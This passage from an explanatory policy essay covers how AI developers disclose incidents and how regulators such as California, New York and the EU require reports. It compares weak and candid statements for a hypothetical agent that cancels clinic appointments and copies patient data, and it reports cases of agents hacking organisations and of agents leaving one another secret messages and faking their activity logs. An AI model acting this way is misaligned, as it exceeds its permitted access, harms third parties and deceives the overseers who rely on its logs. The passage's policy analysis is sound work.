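| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

Spending on compensation and lawyers also fell. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period, so the programme may have caused only part of these declines. The study is at least good evidence that openness didn't cause a surge in lawsuits there.

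Research on apology laws is less encouraging. Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this with eight years of claims from a large national insurer. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons. Doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued, and the average payment rose.

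One explanation is that some patients learn about an error only from the apology. A patient who wakes up from the wrong operation already knows about the error, but one whose doctor misread a test may not. The Michigan patients also learned about errors, but the hospitals had investigated and offered them money. The laws only made it safer to apologize, and many protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault.

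The lawyers' objection is therefore strongest when the victims don't know that anything happened, as with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models hacked. A notice gives such a victim the information it needs to secure its systems and the basis for a claim. The hospital evidence suggests pairing the notice with an investigation and an offer to pay for the damage. Nobody has tested this with AI companies. Their victims may be large firms with their own lawyers, and a single incident could harm far more people than a medical error.

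A developer can also limit its legal risk without hiding anything if it states what happened and leaves terms such as "negligent" to the courts. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, so a company has little reason to be vague about what it has fixed. The same rules let plaintiffs use a company's own admissions, so each sentence that accepts blame carries some risk. The company has to weigh that risk against the risk of a court later seeing what it left out.

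### One incident, two statements

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent that manages bookings for a group of clinics. A contractor builds a copy of the clinics' system but leaves it connected to the real one, and the developer doesn't check. On 3 March the agent cancels 212 real appointments and copies 1,900 patients' names and phone numbers into the test records. The developer's staff discover this on 21 March and tell the clinics that day. By the time the developer announces the incident on 26 March, the clinics have rebooked 140 of the patients whose appointments were cancelled.

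The table sets a weak statement beside a better one, sentence by sentence.

| Weak statement | Better statement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "In an unprecedented event, one of our most advanced agents briefly acted outside its intended environment." | "On 3 March, an AI agent we were testing cancelled 212 patients' appointments and copied 1,900 patients' names and phone numbers." | The weak version advertises the agent and omits the harm. |
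| "A contractor's configuration error caused the issue." | "We didn't check that the test was cut off from the clinics' real system. A contractor had left the two connected, but checking was our job." | The company could have prevented the incident, so it names its own omission first. |
| "The agent believed that it was in a simulation." | "The agent wrote that the bookings were test data. We don't know yet whether that explains what it did." | The company can prove what the agent wrote but not what it believed. |
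| "We notified our partner immediately upon discovery." | "It took us 18 days to notice. We told the clinics that day, and we are telling the public five days later, after helping them to start contacting patients." | "Immediately" hides the longest part of the delay, which the clinics could reveal. |
| "A limited number of people were affected, and we have no evidence of harm." | "The clinics have rebooked 140 patients and are calling the other 72. We don't know yet whether the delay harmed anyone's health." | Having no evidence means little if nobody has finished looking. |
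| "Unlike recent incidents at other companies, this was not a failure of our model." | "We have stopped all tests that use copies of customers' systems, and an outside firm is checking the old ones." | Patients don't care about rivals, and the comparison may have to be withdrawn. |
| "We apologise for any inconvenience." | "We are sorry. We will pay the clinics' costs and compensate patients who lost money. Our next update will be on 9 April, even if we are still investigating." | A cancelled appointment can be more than an inconvenience, and the offer gives the apology some substance. |

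The better statement would probably get worse headlines on the first day, because it gives journalists the number 212. If the company used the weak statement, the clinics, a patient or a reporter would supply that number later, and the word "limited" would start to look dishonest. The company's lawyers might want to cut "but checking was our job". The company could cut it and still say that it hadn't checked, since most readers will work out whose job it was.

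## Reporting rules: what regulators can require and publish

Regulators can limit a developer's choice over whether and when to disclose by requiring it to report certain incidents by a deadline, but in the United States they rarely do. Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that no federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Listed companies must tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell anyone if no data leaked, no investor lost money and no consumer was harmed.

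California, New York and the EU have rules for AI developers, and NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The California entries in the table come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, and the New York entries come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The EU fines come from the law firm WSGR's description.

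| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
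| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new state technology office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
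| US crash-reporting order, as loosened in June 2025 | A crash with an automated system in use at or just before impact | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for many others | NHTSA | Crash data that names the company, with some details withheld | Daily fines (Cruise paid $1.5 million in a settlement) |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 defines a reportable incident in the same words as the California and New York laws. In California and New York, fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws for ignoring it. Both laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes even highly capable models trained with fewer.

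The table omits the White House's October 2026 demand for immediate disclosure because it had no defined trigger, deadline or penalty. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day are voluntary. However, SB 53 lets California accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow such a document would break state law if it then failed to comply with it.

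Congress is considering several proposals. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and reporting, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that the bill's core came from a discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, so the break-in can't have inspired most of it. Another bill would require companies to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, and senators were also discussing a "duty of care" for developers.

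### Why California required no report on Hugging Face

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require serious harm.

| Reportable incident | Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | No, because the damage was far smaller |
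| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because it injured nobody, even if OpenAI had lost control |
| Deception by a model against its developer | Arguable |

An incident falls in the deception category only if the model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. It must also do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

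In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that OpenAI's agents had arguably met the first two conditions. The law excludes only tests designed to make agents deceive their developer, and OpenAI's test was not designed to do that; it measured hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody, far short of 50 casualties, and did limited financial damage.

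Evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. On 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow may still have been right, given the doubt about catastrophic risk. But the order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that a company doesn't have to report until it has established difficult facts, even though reporting is meant to help establish them.

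Even a compulsory report might have contained very little. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to say how long it took to notice the incident or whether there had been warning signs.

The high threshold was partly a political choice. A California Assembly analysis shows that late amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislators had also considered a wider reporting requirement that would have covered some events that hadn't yet harmed anyone, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

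The Office of Emergency Services defends the result by saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, as an emergency agency has little use for a report on every stolen password. But legislators passed SB 53 to collect evidence about AI risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a system in which the government trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, but checks their claims. The government needs information to check those claims, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

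### What the EU was told

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

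The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that this exemption probably covers the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues instead that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and nobody has settled whether a model that escapes from a closed test has entered those conditions.

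The German wiki incident shows how little outsiders learn from a confidential filing. In September, the Commission confirmed an undated report from OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this report to be about the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident and not the wiki one. The two outlets may have understood the Commission's spokesperson differently. Without a public list of filings, readers can't tell which is right, let alone whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

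Euractiv also found that OpenAI hadn't filed a report on RubyGems, a public software library that outside researchers said its agents had targeted in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Companies that decide for themselves which incidents count as "serious" will tend to report those that are already public.

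The AI Office can at least request information from AI companies. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

### Near misses and internal tests

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Two would close most of the gap in California's law by extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

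The classic argument for reporting near misses comes from aviation. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The four developers that used Irregular were in a similar position in 2026.

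The main argument against requiring companies to report near misses is that there could be far too many. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in its wider review. If one in 100,000 had included a blocked attempt to cross a limit, that company alone would have had about 4,810 reports to file. Most would probably describe an agent that gave up after being blocked. California's current trigger misses a lot, but it is easier to apply because a company can usually tell whether someone has died.

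Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or failed safeguards, and let an agency refine the list over time. This is sensible in principle, but companies would have a lot of discretion over what counts as "unexpected". The federal definition of a control incident would be easier to enforce. Companies could report each control incident separately and give only periodic counts of near misses, with details of any new kind.

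Testers try to make models fail, so a company that had to report every failure might choose easier internal tests. A rule can avoid most of this risk by exempting behaviour that the test was designed to provoke and that stayed inside the test environment. Exempting all internal use would leave out the most capable models, because developers run these themselves before anyone else can, often with fewer safeguards. A company that has to report only what its risk assessments find can also avoid reports by assessing less, unless a rule sets how thorough the assessments must be.

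OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says this could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford such systems. OpenAI made a similar point about small companies a year earlier, when it opposed state rules. Kimura's objection applies more to monitoring than to reporting, since writing up a known incident costs much less than monitoring every training run. But requiring reporting without monitoring gives companies a reason not to look for incidents.

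### Fixed deadlines and staged reports

Anthropic told the White House about the false Philadelphia tip within 11 days of finding it. If the state laws had covered that incident, this would have met California's reporting deadline but missed New York's by more than a week. New York's deadline also starts running earlier, when the developer learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that an incident happened, so a company can't postpone it by describing a probable incident as still under investigation.

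A short deadline produces thin reports that may be wrong about the cause, while a long one leaves other possible victims without a warning. Regulators can avoid this trade-off by requiring reports in stages. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer files a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest starting with a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem.

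Fixed deadlines still matter when companies report in stages, because a regulator can enforce "72 hours" much more easily than "without undue delay". Follow-up reports can become a formality, as Cruise's second report to NHTSA did. California's law only provides that a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more. Requiring developers to correct any statement they know to be wrong or incomplete would be stronger.

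### Warning the victims

The AI laws in the table direct reports to governments, and none of them contains a general duty for developers to warn any organisation their models break into. State data breach laws don't fill this gap very well, because they mostly put the duty to notify people on the organisation whose data was exposed. When a model does the hacking, that organisation may not know about the breach, even though the developer does.

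Breach laws provide some of the best evidence that compulsory notice reduces harm. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Notice lets people watch their accounts or change their passwords, and companies may be more careful if they know they would have to send it.

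The benefit is modest. Breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws prevented perhaps 2% of the total. The true effect could be larger, because people who are warned are more likely to notice and report a theft, which raises the recorded count. Notification might also help more after an AI break-in, since a hacked company can fix the vulnerability, while a person whose social security number has leaked can do little about it.

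### Penalties and safe harbours

A fine for hiding an incident raises C, the cost of an exposed cover-up. A safe harbour lowers D, the cost of disclosure, by shielding a company from some penalties if it reports promptly and candidly. In the earlier example, with D at 10 and C at 40, silence was cheaper than disclosure when the chance of discovery was below 25%. The table treats those figures as millions of dollars and assumes a company caught hiding an incident pays the maximum fine.

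| Rule | D | C | Silence is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or safe harbour | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| California's maximum fine | 10 | 41 | 24% |
| EU's maximum fine, for a company with $10 billion in turnover | 10 | 340 | 3% |
| Safe harbour that halves the cost of disclosure | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |

California's fine barely matters to a company of this size. The state would need a $40 million fine to match the safe harbour. The EU's maximum fine is a much stronger deterrent in theory, but regulators seldom impose it, and a company may not expect them to.

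American aviation has used a limited safe harbour since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of hazards and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported within ten days.

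The waiver covers only unintentional violations, and it excludes crimes, accidents and people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports, so the system clearly gets people to report. It is harder to show how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

An AI safe harbour with the same limits would protect a developer that reported a near miss, but not one whose agents had already broken into a hospital, which seems about right. GovAI recommends a pilot scheme to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also argues for protection from legal liability and for sanctions against negligent or deliberate misreporting. The sanctions are essential because a company can file on time and still leave out the worst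 part of an incident, as Cruise did.

Protection from liability is more controversial than protection from fines, because it could leave victims to pay for the damage. A regulator could waive its own penalties and still let victims sue. The company's lawyers would then worry that its report could help a plaintiff, which is the problem Hoefer raises, and the company might put less in it. One compromise would be to bar the report as evidence but let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

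The aviation scheme also protects individuals, who may be more willing to talk than their employer is. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who take certain concerns to the authorities, but its new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who noticed a strange log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

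### Confidential reports and public ones

Companies report incidents more candidly when they know rivals, journalists and attackers won't read their reports. The reports may also describe unpatched flaws or name victims, and both California and New York exempt them from public records laws. But a regulator that keeps a report secret can look complicit if the report later becomes public, as Japan's government did after keeping the TEPCO tip from the public for two years.

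Aviation avoids this problem by publishing hazards without naming the people who reported them. NASA sends out alerts about urgent dangers, issues a monthly newsletter and lets anyone search a database of anonymized reports. If a crash later resembles an old report, the authorities can show how they handled that report.

AI regulators can't copy this completely, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A summary stating that agents had used an old German wiki to swap tips would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. If a regulator removes enough detail to hide the company, it may also remove what others could learn from the incident.

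The yearly summaries in California and New York also have this weakness, and they are slow. An incident early in 2027 might not appear in California's summary until 2028. The summaries include only incidents the law covers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If nobody has filed a report, California's first summary will show no incidents, even though AI agents broke into several companies that year.

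Delayed publication would work better in a small industry. Within days of receiving a report, the regulator could announce its date and general type, then publish the report itself after, say, 90 days. The regulator could remove names and details of unpatched flaws, and would have to explain any longer delay in writing. A 90-day limit would have required Japan's government to go public about 21 months earlier. A public list of these announcements would also have settled whether OpenAI reported the wiki.

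Companies might write more cautiously if they knew the public would read their reports three months later, but nobody has measured how much less candid this would make AI developers. Companies have kept filing reports under the crash-reporting order even though NHTSA publishes the data under their names. This suggests that public reports can work, although the prospect of publication didn't make Cruise candid.

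A regulator can use a report before publishing it. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to pass information to officials who can act on it. They note that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. GovAI recommends sharing lessons across the industry. A warning to check for a particular fault doesn't have to name the company that had it.

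### Who should investigate

A developer understands its own systems and can start investigating an incident within the hour, but it also has an interest in what the investigation finds. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, it limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so their report could explain a good deal about the agents but much less about the company's decisions.

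GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a permanent agency to carry out such investigations. The model in aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA and so can criticise it. US law bars plaintiffs from using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

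Such an agency would be expensive, and it would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the work. It would also work more slowly than a developer's own staff. But it would be needed only for the most serious cases. Meanwhile, regulators could approve outside groups such as METR and set the terms of access, so that the company under investigation doesn't decide which weeks the investigation covers.

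Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. After the July attack, Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own logs whose agents were responsible. Finally, GovAI recommends that regulators require developers to make plans to fix what went wrong, and check that they did.

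### The cost of too many reports

Each additional report takes time to prepare and review. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents is meant to limit overlapping duties and "reporting fatigue" among companies, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. In 2025 NHTSA gave carmakers more time to report crashes and stopped collecting reports of some minor ones. Too many reports can also overwhelm regulators. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident reports among the choices that will shape California's system for years.

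It is less clear whether the public also gets tired of notices. The nearest evidence comes from data breach letters, which Americans receive in large numbers. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a survey for the research organisation RAND, found that only 11% of those who remembered a recent notice had stopped dealing with the company, but 62% had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. So most people didn't ignore the notice when it gave them something useful to do. The survey probably understates fatigue, though, because people who threw the letter away unread wouldn't remember it.

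These figures suggest sending notices to people who can act on them and putting the rest in a register that specialists and journalists can search. Most readers could not act on daily announcements of blocked near misses, and would either worry or stop reading them.

Published counts can also mislead. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 20 and detects 25%. The first will report nine incidents and the second will report five. Customers who compare these totals will choose the company with more incidents, and both developers will have a commercial reason to monitor less. Regulators that publish counts should therefore also publish how much each company checked, such as the share of agent runs it reviewed and how often its monitors caught incidents planted as a test.
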